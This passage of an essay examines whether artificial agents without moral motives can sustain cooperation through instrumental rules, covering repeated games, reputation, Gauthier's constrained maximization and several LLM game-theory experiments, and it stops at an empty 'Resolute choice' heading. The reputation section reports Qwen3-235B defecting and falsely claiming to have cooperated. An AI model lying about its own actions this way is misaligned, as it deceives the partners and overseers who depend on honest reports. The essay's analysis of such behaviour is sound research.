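# Instrumental rules as a basis for cooperation among artificial agents without moral motivation

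## What it means to follow a rule only as a means

An instrumental rule is a rule that an agent adopts or obeys because doing so serves the agent's own goals. A trader who repays every loan on time, purely to keep borrowing cheaply, follows such a rule. Political philosophers have asked since the seventeenth century how much cooperation can rest on such rules. The question now also applies to artificial agents, which are software systems that negotiate, buy and share resources for people and firms. Many of them run on language models. These systems may have no moral motives, so it matters how far they can cooperate without them.

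Most philosophical work on the subject is contractarian, meaning that it justifies rules by the agreement of those who live under them. Moehler (2013), in *The scope of instrumental morality*, traces the instrumental approach from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* appeared in 1986. Moehler also describes where a purely instrumental theory applies. People who share moral ideals have little use for one because they can build rules on those ideals. When people share an end, such as avoiding violent conflict, but no moral ideals, instrumental reasoning may be their only common basis for rules. Artificial agents that different firms build for different purposes could easily be in that position.

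### How an instrumental agent chooses

An instrumental agent chooses only by how well an action serves its own goals. The idea comes from instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. This puts no limit on the ends. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will start it. His intention to press the button fits his goal. Moehler likewise allows an agent's interests to be economic, religious, political or even moral, and to concern the agent itself or other people.

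An agent can follow a rule only as a means without being selfish. For example, one agent might work only to vaccinate children and another only to preserve a forest. Neither wants anything for itself, but if they draw on the same budget, each will break an agreement with the other whenever doing so would vaccinate enough extra children or save enough extra trees.

If keeping promises can be one of an agent's goals, even a scrupulously honest agent would count as instrumental. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, sets such agents aside because assuming a taste for following rules explains very little about why agents follow them. The harder question is whether agents have a reason to keep rules when none of their goals is about keeping rules.

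### Three ways of acting on a rule

Suppose several agents share a server and have agreed to use it for at most ten minutes an hour each. One night, an agent could finish a valuable job by running for twenty minutes, and nobody would notice.

An agent that obeys the rule only when each act of obedience benefits it will take the extra ten minutes. It chooses case by case, judging each act by its future consequences, regardless of earlier plans or promises. Philosophers call this modular rationality, and Moehler counts it among the assumptions of orthodox rational choice theory. McClennen calls the underlying principle separability. It requires an agent at any point in a plan to choose as it would if it faced the remaining options for the first time, with no history behind it. The agent therefore ignores its agreement about the server, except where breaking it would have bad consequences for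 the agent later. For such an agent, a rule is what McClennen, following John Rawls, calls a maxim, which is a summary of what has usually worked, open to exceptions whenever an exception looks better.

Another agent might adopt the ten-minute limit as a lasting policy because it expects to do better over the years with the policy than without it. It then stops asking each night whether the limit benefits it, and keeps to ten minutes even when twenty would serve it better. It would drop the policy if the policy as a whole stopped benefiting it, for instance because everyone else had abandoned the limit.

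A moral constraint is a rule that an agent treats as binding even when breaking it would serve its goals better. An agent that treated the limit as a moral constraint would also stop at ten minutes, but its obedience would not depend on what the policy earned over the years. Gerald Gaus, whose theory of social morality Moehler discusses, thinks that people follow moral rules in roughly this way.

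The lasting policy is the difficult case because it is justified instrumentally but requires the agent to pass up a gain. *Rules and Practical Reasoning*, a thesis, presents this difficulty as a dilemma. A rule seems irrelevant if it picks out the act that best serves the agent's goals, since the agent would have chosen that act anyway, and irrational to follow if it picks out any other act. The thesis argues in response that adopting a rule removes the later choice, so the agent has nothing left to decide when the case comes up. McClennen's agent can still choose, but it regulates its later choices by its earlier plan as long as events unfold as it expected. Philosophers disagree about whether a purely instrumental agent can do either.

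On most nights all three agents stop at ten minutes, and an observer could not tell them apart. Hobbes separated conduct from character in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that a man may refrain from unjust acts out of fear and still be unjust, because his will follows "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". The same ambiguity appears in current work with artificial agents. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), which tests language-model agents on making and keeping contracts, includes a comparison agent that always complies and does as well as it can within the contract's terms. One justification given for this agent is instrumental, that others will sign contracts with an agent that commits itself to comply. Its record of compliance would look the same if its motive were moral.

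### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet everyone is worse off if no one cooperates than if everyone does. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version about trade, which suits this subject better.

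Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it, without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps, each has a cap worth 2. If both keep them, each has a cap worth 1. If Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, Bill has two caps, worth 3 to him, and Rose has nothing. Handing over the cap is cooperation and keeping it is defection, a term that covers both choosing the non-cooperative action and breaking an agreement.

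| Payoffs (Bill, Rose) | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for him by 1 in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. Bill can work this out from his own payoffs, without knowing what Rose wants or whether she is rational. Rose's position is the same, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2.

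A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If only one cooperates, that player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated. Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game because it cast doubt on the view that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

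The numbers measure how well each outcome serves a player's goals, including everything the player cares about. If Bill cared enough about Rose's cap collection, his numbers would be different and the dilemma might disappear. But unselfish agents can still face the dilemma. The vaccinating agent and the forest-preserving agent can have exactly the payoffs in the table, with vaccinations and trees in place of caps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, members of a group who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than they would have otherwise.

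### Hobbes's Foole and the compliance problem

Bill and Rose could promise to swap, but a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. Suppose Rose has to hand over her cap first. Bill then has both caps, and he can keep his promise and end up with 2, or break it and end up with 3. If he chooses case by case, he breaks it. Rose can predict this, so she keeps her cap, and each ends up with 1. This is the compliance problem, in which an agent may gain by agreeing to a rule and then breaking it. The problem can hurt the would-be cheat as well as the partner, because Bill loses a swap he wanted.

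McClennen works through a longer game with the same logic, in which a fully kept agreement would give each player 4. Players who choose case by case cannot achieve this. On one interpretation of the game, the best they can do is pay an outsider to guarantee the agreement, which leaves each of them with 3 after the payment.

The classic defender of breaking a promise is the Foole, a character in *Leviathan*. He accepts that covenants exist and that people call breaching them injustice, but he asks whether injustice may sometimes accord with reason, especially when the gain is large enough to put the cheat beyond the reach of other people's blame and power. His main example is seizing a kingdom. He argues that if everyone's voluntary acts aim at their own benefit, then a breach that brings the greatest benefit cannot be against reason.

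Hobbes replies that mutual promises do not bind when neither party has performed and no power exists to make them perform. The Foole's challenge therefore arises only when the other party has already performed, as Rose has in the example above, or when a power exists that can compel performance. Hobbes gives two main reasons for keeping faith in these situations. First, the wisdom of an act depends on what one could foresee, so a breach that happens to turn out well may still have been foolish. Second, nobody survives in a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so a protective alliance will admit or keep him only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on that. Hobbes adds that an attempt to seize a kingdom is unlikely to succeed, and that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel in turn.

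These are good arguments against an agent that cheats openly or is likely to be caught. They also depend on very high stakes. If expulsion means death, even a small chance of discovery outweighs most gains. The arguments are much weaker when a breach is hard to detect, or when an agent can leave one group and join another under a new name. David Hume later described the "sensible knave", who keeps up the appearance of morality while secretly taking opportunities for gain. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer. Part of Hume's case for virtue is that people who break its rules lose their peace of mind and cannot bear to examine themselves, but an agent without moral motivation has no such peace of mind to lose. Gauthier later answered the Foole by asking which dispositions benefit an agent, rather than which individual acts do.

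Hobbes's second remedy is force. He thinks justice needs a coercive power whose punishments exceed the benefit people expect from a breach. With the payoffs above, a breach earns Bill 1 more than compliance, so a penalty above 1 removes the temptation if it is certain. Detection is rarely certain, and if the authorities catch a fraction q of breaches, the penalty must exceed 1/q, or 10 when they catch one breach in ten. Moehler adds that enforcement itself uses up resources, so a society that relies on it ends up with less than one whose members comply without it.

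### Kant's nation of devils

In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace, Immanuel Kant wrote that the problem of organizing a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". He was replying to people who thought that a republic would need a nation of angels. The devils need general laws for their own preservation, but each secretly wants to be exempt from them. The solution is a constitution under which their private intentions check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions.

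Kant's claim about the devils concerns public conduct under coercive law. He says that a person under such a constitution becomes a good citizen "even if not a morally good person". He does not suggest that the devils would become morally better, keep cooperating if the coercion ended, or behave well in matters the law does not cover.

It is less clear whether the devils could build the state themselves. Bark's *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* (2025) discusses a reading by William Clohesy, who stresses that Kant calls the problem soluble *for* devils and does not quite say *by* them. On that reading, a wise lawgiver supplies the constitution, and the devils merely see that obeying it suits their interests. But Kant also writes that people can organize their hostile inclinations so that they "compel themselves to submit to coercive laws", which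 suggests that at least some of the enforcement comes from the people themselves.

Bark raises a practical objection to Clohesy's version. Beings who obey only from calculation will break the law whenever they see the slightest chance of getting away with it, and the first violation could set off many more. Enforcement would have to be almost perfect and punishments very harsh, even for trivial offences. This overstates the problem a little, because an imperfect detection rate can still deter a calculating devil if the penalty rises as the chance of detection falls. But the objection still largely holds where detection is close to zero, and if the judges and police are devils too, they need a reason to do their work honestly.

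Kant extends the argument to relations between states, which have no common ruler, by appealing to mutual interest. War disrupts trade, so states that depend on trade end up promoting peace "without any moral urge". He holds that this tendency is reliable enough to make peace worth working for but too uncertain to support a prediction.

### What stable cooperation has to mean

Two agents may cooperate today because neither has noticed a chance to cheat, or because nothing has yet gone wrong between them. A claim that cooperation is stable is testable only if it specifies the disturbances the cooperation survives. Four disturbances matter most for instrumental agents.

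The Foole raises the problem of temptation. To test whether an agent still cooperates when tempted, an experimenter can increase the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, or let the agent believe that nobody is watching. Agents that cooperate only when the reward for defecting is small have not solved the compliance problem.

Another danger is that a group whose members cooperate because they have learned what to expect of one another may meet a stranger that exploits them. If cooperation then collapses, it was stable only while the group was closed to newcomers. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tests for this danger with an agent designed to exploit unconditional compliers. The defence it models is conditional compliance, in which whether an agent complies depends on whether its partner does.

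Agents misread instructions, lose messages and mistake one another's actions. If both players answer every apparent defection with permanent defection, one garbled message is enough to reduce their payoffs permanently from 2 each per round to 1 each. A workable rule must let players resume cooperation after an accident without letting a cheat pass off deliberate defections as accidents.

The last disturbance is selection for higher payoffs. In evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, strategies that earn more spread through the population. Something similar could happen among artificial agents if developers and users keep only the versions that score best. Suppose that a share x of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and partners meet at random. A cooperator earns 2x on average, while a defector earns 3x from cooperators and 1 − x from other defectors, or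 1 + 2x in total. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators whatever the value of x, so they spread, and the average payoff falls from 2 towards 1. This can happen without any agent reasoning its way to defection. To survive selection, cooperators have to earn at least as much as the defectors around them, which requires changing either whom they meet or the payoff from defecting.

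## Rules kept up by repeated dealings and reputation

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting raises Bill's payoff by 1 and has no later consequences for him. If he and Rose expect to trade again, she can make her future cooperation depend on what he does today, and defecting may then lose him more than it gains him. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity. It requires only that each agent remember what the other did and value its own later payoffs.

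### When a conditional rule pays

Suppose that Bill and Rose each bring a new cap to every meeting, and that each meeting is followed by another with probability δ, the continuation probability. Both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever", which game theorists call grim trigger.

If Bill keeps cooperating, he earns 2 in every round that takes place. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after with probability δ², and so on, so his expected total is

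2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If he defects now, he earns 3 in this round. Rose then defects for ever, his best reply is to do the same, and he earns 1 in each later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. This threshold is also the gain from one defection, 3 − 2, divided by the difference between the payoffs from successful defection and mutual defection, 3 − 1.

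| δ | Average number of rounds | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. Bill gains nothing by waiting to defect in a later round either, because he faces the same expected future each time. Rose's threat is credible too. Once both are defecting, neither can do better by returning to cooperation alone, so carrying out the punishment costs her nothing. (Punishments that do cost the punisher raise a problem of their own.)

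An agent that chooses case by case can therefore keep the rule. When δ is above the threshold, cooperating is Bill's best act in each round, so he doesn't have to pass up a gain to keep the rule, as the agent with the ten-minute server limit did to stick to its policy.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the reward for defecting rises from 3 to 10, δ must be at least 8/9. A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives the example of a seller who earns 3 from each honest sale and 4 from passing off poor goods. A cheated customer never returns, so the seller earns 0 in every later round, and honesty is at least as profitable as cheating once δ reaches 1/4.

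### What the folk theorem proves

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew for years that repetition could support cooperation before anyone published a full proof. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved an influential version in 1986. For two players, they showed that if δ is close enough to 1, any pair of average payoffs the players can produce is the outcome of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they could secure whatever the other does. In the cap game, that minimum is 1 per round, because a player who always defects never gets less.

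Mutual cooperation, at 2 each, is one such outcome. Another is a less equal arrangement in which Bill defects every third round while Rose always cooperates. Any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. Bill averages 2.33 per round and Rose 1.33. With δ = 0.9, when Bill is due to take Rose's cap for nothing, she can expect about 12.6 in total if she goes along with it and 10 if she refuses. If she defects one round earlier, she gets 12 instead of 13.4. She is therefore better off accepting the arrangement, as long as she expects Bill to insist on it.

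Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, just as mutual defection is in a single round. Two agents with long futures, good memories and no misunderstandings can therefore keep getting a payoff of 1 each indefinitely without either making a mistake.

The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible without moral motives, but doesn't predict that it will occur. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what each expects of the other, and those expectations must come from elsewhere, such as from custom, communication or training. The equilibria also don't have to benefit anyone outside the game. For example, sellers can use the same threats to help keep prices high at their customers' expense.

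### A known last round

Now suppose Bill and Rose know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round 10, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect regardless of what happened before. Since both will defect in round 10 anyway, threatening to do so can't deter defection in round 9, and both defect then too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the resulting collapse of cooperation unravelling. It happens even if the players don't know the exact number of rounds, as long as they know there is a maximum. If there can be no sixteenth round, the argument starts from round 15.

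Cooperation among people rarely unravels completely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso 2026) reports that cooperation among human players typically settles at 10 to 20 per cent in the final round. One explanation, from David Kreps and colleagues, is that players are unsure about each other. Cooperating in round 9 lowers Bill's payoff by 1. But suppose there is a chance x that Rose will cooperate in round 10 if Bill cooperates in round 9, and defect if he doesn't. Cooperating then also gains him 2x on average, so he should wait until round 10 to defect if x is above one half. With more rounds to go, a smaller chance is enough.

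Affonso tested 25 language models in 38 games, telling them how many rounds they would play. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7 per cent in every round. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 began at 99 to 100 per cent and still cooperated about 56 and 57 per cent of the time in round 10. The round-10 figures for the Opus models may understate their willingness to cooperate, because some of their scripted opponents always defect and Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection. The percentages are rough because each of the larger models had only one trial per combination of game and opponent.

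Gemini 3 Pro behaved as one would expect of an instrumental agent whose partner rewards cooperation. A partner could rely on it for nine rounds but would lose by relying on it in the tenth. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a repeated market game, where an agent raised its output slightly in round 9 and chose the quantity that maximized its own profit in the final round.

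The obvious remedy is to leave the number of rounds open. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the number of the current round. The models kept cooperating at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15. Backward induction requires a known last round, so this cooperation is compatible with self-interest, although it doesn't prove that self-interest caused it.

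### Mistakes and hidden defections

Under grim trigger, cooperation cannot resume after an accident. If each player has a 1 per cent chance per round of misreading the other's act, cooperation has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 50 rounds.

A milder rule, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It became famous for beating far more elaborate programs in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It too handles mistakes badly. If Rose wrongly believes that Bill defected, she defects in the next round, he copies her in the round after, and they take turns exploiting each other. Each then averages 1.5 per round, down from 2.

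Under a generous version of the rule, players forgive some defections. If each player forgives a defection with probability 0.1, the feud lasts ten rounds on average. Forgiving more often would end it sooner but also encourage cheating. In the cap game, Bill gains 1 at once by defecting but loses 2 in the next round if Rose retaliates. If she forgives with probability g, he has no reason to defect as long as 2δ(1 − g) is at least 1. She can therefore safely forgive up to 37.5 per cent of defections at δ = 0.8, but none at δ = 0.5.

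Language models differ widely in how much they forgive. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 83.6 and 0.3 per cent. This is close to grim trigger, so it would be fragile wherever messages can get lost. A model's forgiveness can also change with the mix of players. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in Axelrod's style that mixed language models with ten classic strategies. When they repeatedly reintroduced an agent that moved at random, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of cooperating after being exploited rose from 3.4 to 11 per cent, and GPT-4o mini's from 15.5 to 23.4 per cent.

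Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with than honest error. Suppose Rose notices a defection with probability q and then defects forever. A defection still gains Bill 1, but he expects to lose only q × δ/(1 − δ) in later rounds. At δ = 0.8 this is 4q, so he cooperates only if she would notice at least one defection in four. If she notices one in ten, δ has to be above 0.9. Punishing on suspicion alone would not solve the problem, because she would also punish honest partners whose acts she had misread.

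### Large groups and partners who disappear

Bill and Rose can each punish the other without hurting anyone else. In a group that maintains something in common, such as a shared server, a member who stops cooperating to punish one defector hurts everybody. A strict rule, which punishes any apparent defection, is also likely to trigger punishment by mistake. With 100 members and a 1 per cent chance of misreading each one in a round, only 37 per cent of rounds pass without an error. The group can tolerate a few defections, but this gives each member a reason to defect.

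*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missed contribution can make a group fail. Six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to fill a common pool to 120 units, contributing 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If they failed, they risked losing everything they had kept. Six players who each contribute 2 units per round reach the target exactly, so if one contributes nothing in the last round, the pool ends at 118. In groups that mixed different language models, a single shortfall of this kind often caused failure when the players were otherwise contributing exact equal shares. Groups that had contributed more than they needed could still reach the target.

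A larger population also weakens reciprocity between pairs. Suppose that Bill trades each round with one of n possible partners, drawn at random, and that only the partner he cheated will punish him. He meets that partner in one later round out of n on average, so his expected loss shrinks to δ/(n(1 − δ)), and cooperating is in his interest only if δ is at least n/(n + 1). With one partner, this threshold is the familiar 1/2. In a population of 100 agents, where n is 99, it is 0.99.

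Partners who can leave, or return under another name, escape punishment. If Bill can find a new and trusting partner after each defection, he earns 3 every round. At δ = 0.8, this is worth 15, compared with 10 for cooperating with the same partner throughout. This matters for software agents because a new account may cost almost nothing.

One defence is to make newcomers earn trust. Suppose every newcomer must hand over a cap in its first round and receive nothing in return. An agent that defects and changes its name gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so δ of at least 1/2 is again enough to deter it. The drawback is that honest newcomers also lose 2 in their first round.

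### Reputation

If other agents learn what Bill did to Rose, they can punish him on her behalf. This is indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps those who have helped others. It works like repeated play, except that the punishment comes from strangers. Hobbes relied on it when he warned the Foole that no alliance would knowingly admit a man who breaks his covenants.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a game in which no two agents meet twice. In each round, one member of a pair can give up c so that the other gains b, and in the next round, with new partners, givers become receivers. A giver who helps loses c now and, if it keeps its good reputation, gains b one round later. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the discount factor is at least c/b. The discount factor measures how much a payoff in the next round counts today, and it plays the same role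 in the calculation as δ. In their experiments c was 1 and b was 5, so the threshold was 0.2.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this fails when only the two parties see what happened, because defection is then the only equilibrium that holds at every stage of the game. A public record or truthful public gossip makes cooperation possible, though permanent defection also remains an equilibrium. If the agents know which round is last, cooperation fails even with a perfect public record, for the same reason it did with Bill and Rose.

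The record also needs to show why an agent refused to help. Suppose Max has cheated and Ann must decide whether to help him. Image scoring, the simplest reputation rule, raises an agent's score whenever it helps and lowers it whenever it refuses. If Ann refuses Max, she saves 1 but looks like a cheat herself, and the next giver may deny her a benefit of 5. If Ann cares only about her own payoff, she will therefore help him. If everyone in her position does the same, Max never suffers for cheating, and the reason to cooperate disappears.

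Better rules also take the recipient's standing into account, so that refusing Max, a known cheat, doesn't count against Ann. These rules require more information, because an observer has to know Max's standing when Ann refused him, which may depend on whom he had refused earlier and why. An observer who missed Max's offence will take Ann for a cheat and refuse her in turn, and other observers may then misjudge that refusal.

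The experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that language can carry some of this information. They told nine agents at a time to maximize their own long-run reward, and in some runs let each receiver post a public message about the giver. The four reasoning models never cooperated without messages, as the theory predicts, but cooperated at rates between 0.69 and 1.00 with them. When the experimenters replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 with no agreed meaning, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 0.98 to 0.20. Agreeing that 1 meant approval raised it to 0.99. Another model, Qwen3-235B, reached only 0.36 with the agreed signal, compared with 0.69 with full messages.

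Gossip can be false, and lying can serve an agent's goals. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which givers could report on themselves. Qwen3-235B then stopped cooperating entirely and reported its own acts truthfully in only 36 per cent of rounds. In one case it reasoned that, because there was no track record in the first round, it could defect, claim to have cooperated and leave later agents unsure whom to believe. It ended up with nothing because its partners did the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode always cooperated and told the truth.

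Reputation is even more useful if agents can choose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini rate one another, gossip, and decide whom to keep dealing with. In a scenario where agents could choose to join an energy-saving programme, the share taking part was 0.19 without RepuNet and 0.85 with it. Cooperation rose from 0.09 to 0.93 in a prisoner's dilemma and from 0.17 to 0.98 in an investment game. Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those with bad ones.

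Most of the effect came from the ratings. Participation in the energy programme fell only to 0.81 without gossip, but to 0.29 without ratings. Gossip may have mattered little because about 90 per cent of it was positive, so little of it could warn agents about cheats. The study is weaker evidence about instrumental agents, because Ren and colleagues set up some of the 20 agents to put collective welfare first. It shows that reputation can keep a mixed population cooperating, but not how a population without such agents would have fared.

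### Whether language models respond to the length of the future

If an agent cooperates only because of what it expects to gain later, it should stop when the future becomes short enough. Two of the studies above tested this. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the chance that a match would end after each round, which they set at 10, 25 or 75 per cent in different tournaments. With their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for the probability of continuing is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, so grim trigger can support cooperation in the first two conditions but not in the third. Zhu and colleagues varied the discount factor in the version with public messages, using one value below the threshold of 0.2 and two above it.

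| Model and study | Shortest future | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Payne and Alloui-Cros; δ = 0.25, 0.75, 0.9) | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini (same study) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini (Zhu and colleagues; discount factor 0.1, 0.5, 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode (same study) | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Kimi-K2 (same study) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
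| GPT-4o mini (same study) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much as the theory predicts for an instrumental agent. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost regardless of how long play was expected to continue, even though it was prompted in both studies to maximize its own total score. This made it a good partner but also easy to exploit. In the tournament with the shortest expected play, copies of Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. The two had earned similar scores per move, 2.21 and 2.17, but the tournament rewarded any lead over the average.

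Neither study is conclusive. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and because the population changed from phase to phase, a model's cooperation rate partly reflects its remaining opponents. Zhu and colleagues' standard prompt explained how to check whether a player would gain by departing from a strategy once, which may have led the models towards the textbook answer. Removing the explanation made little difference to the two strongest reasoning models, but the published comparison covers only the discount factor of 0.99, where they cooperated anyway. The models in both studies are also well behind the best current ones.

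A model may also react to a description of the future without working out what it implies. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But its cooperation did not drop in the last round of the games with a fixed end. It seems to have treated these as two kinds of game and played each by habit.

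When all the players share a habit of contributing, their behavior can look like reciprocity. Huynh and colleagues tested five models in the common-pool game, grouping six copies of the same model together and varying the chance that a failed group would lose its savings. Four of the models paid in roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid in when the risk was zero and contributing could only cost them money. When a model played with scripted partners that made every contribution a loss, none of the five consistently stopped contributing.

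## Rules an agent binds itself to without enforcement

An agent that cooperates only to protect its future has no reason to cooperate in the last round of a game, or with a stranger it will never meet again if nobody else will find out. Gauthier (1986) argued in *Morals by Agreement* that an instrumental agent can have a reason to cooperate even then. Like Hobbes answering the Foole, he relies on people choosing their partners. If Rose trades only with people she expects to keep their word, being someone who keeps his word can get Bill trades he would otherwise miss. It is harder to explain why he should still keep his word once Rose has done her part.

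### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that is best for it given what others do. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit it more. It defects against partners it expects to defect, and it cooperates only on terms that are nearly fair under his theory of fair division.

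In a ten-round game, a straightforward maximizer and a constrained maximizer might both play tit for tat for the first nine rounds. In round 10 the straightforward maximizer defects, while the constrained maximizer cooperates if it expects its partner to be constrained too. By cooperating, it gives up a gain of 1 in the cap game and gets nothing later in return. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) quotes Gauthier's insistence that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

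### When the disposition pays

Dividing the cap payoffs by 3 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get 2/3 each, and two defectors get 1/3 each.

Suppose members of a large population meet once, in random pairs. A share r of them are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward maximizers. They can judge one another's dispositions, but imperfectly. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A constrained maximizer that meets a straightforward one mistakenly trusts it with probability q, and then gets 0 while its partner gets 1. In all other cases, both defect.

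Mutual defection gives everyone 1/3 to start from. A constrained maximizer gains a further 1/3 when it meets and recognises one of its own kind, which has probability rp. It loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which has probability (1 − r)q. Its expected payoff is therefore

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains a further 2/3 each time it fools a constrained one, which has probability rq, so it can expect

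1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximizer does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Dividing both sides by rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

Constrained maximizers must recognise each other more than 2 + (1 − r)/r times as often as they mistakenly trust straightforward maximizers, where r is the constrained share of the population. The 2 is there because exploiting a partner gains twice as much as cooperating with one. The fraction is the number of straightforward maximizers for each constrained one, so it grows quickly as constrained maximizers become rare. When half the population is constrained, the ratio of recognition to mistaken trust must exceed 3. When a tenth is constrained, it must exceed 11, so agents that recognise each other 88 per cent of the time would have to trust fewer than 8 per cent of the straightforward maximizers they met.

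The table shows the payoffs when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Ratio p/q must exceed | Payoff if constrained | Payoff if straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With this ratio, the two dispositions earn the same when a third of the population is constrained. If agents that earn more multiply, constrained maximizers spread when they start above a third and die out when they start below it. Agents that always cooperate have no such threshold. Unlike constrained maximizers, they don't distinguish between partners, so defectors out-earn them whatever their share of the population.

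The condition also depends heavily on how tempting defection is. If the reward for defecting on a cooperator rises from 3 caps' worth to 10, as in the test of temptation described earlier, exploiting a partner gains nine times as much as cooperating with one. The 2 in the condition then becomes a 9, and the ratio must exceed 10 even in a population split evenly between the two kinds.

*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds to the model the accidental exploitation that can occur when one constrained maximizer misjudges another. With the payoffs used here, this does little damage on average. One of the pair gets 1 and the other 0, so together they do better than if both had defected.

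Franssen's main, more serious criticism is that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules and don't choose their dispositions rationally. The calculation treats r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, r depends on what they choose. When r is close to zero, a constrained maximizer almost never meets another, so nobody has a reason to be the first to become one. When r is close to 1 and p is more than twice q, nobody gains by ceasing to be one. Both populations sustain themselves, and as with the folk theorem, something outside the argument has to settle which one the agents end up in. A firm that deploys thousands of copies of one agent can raise r a long way in a single step, which no individual person can do.

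### Resolute choice

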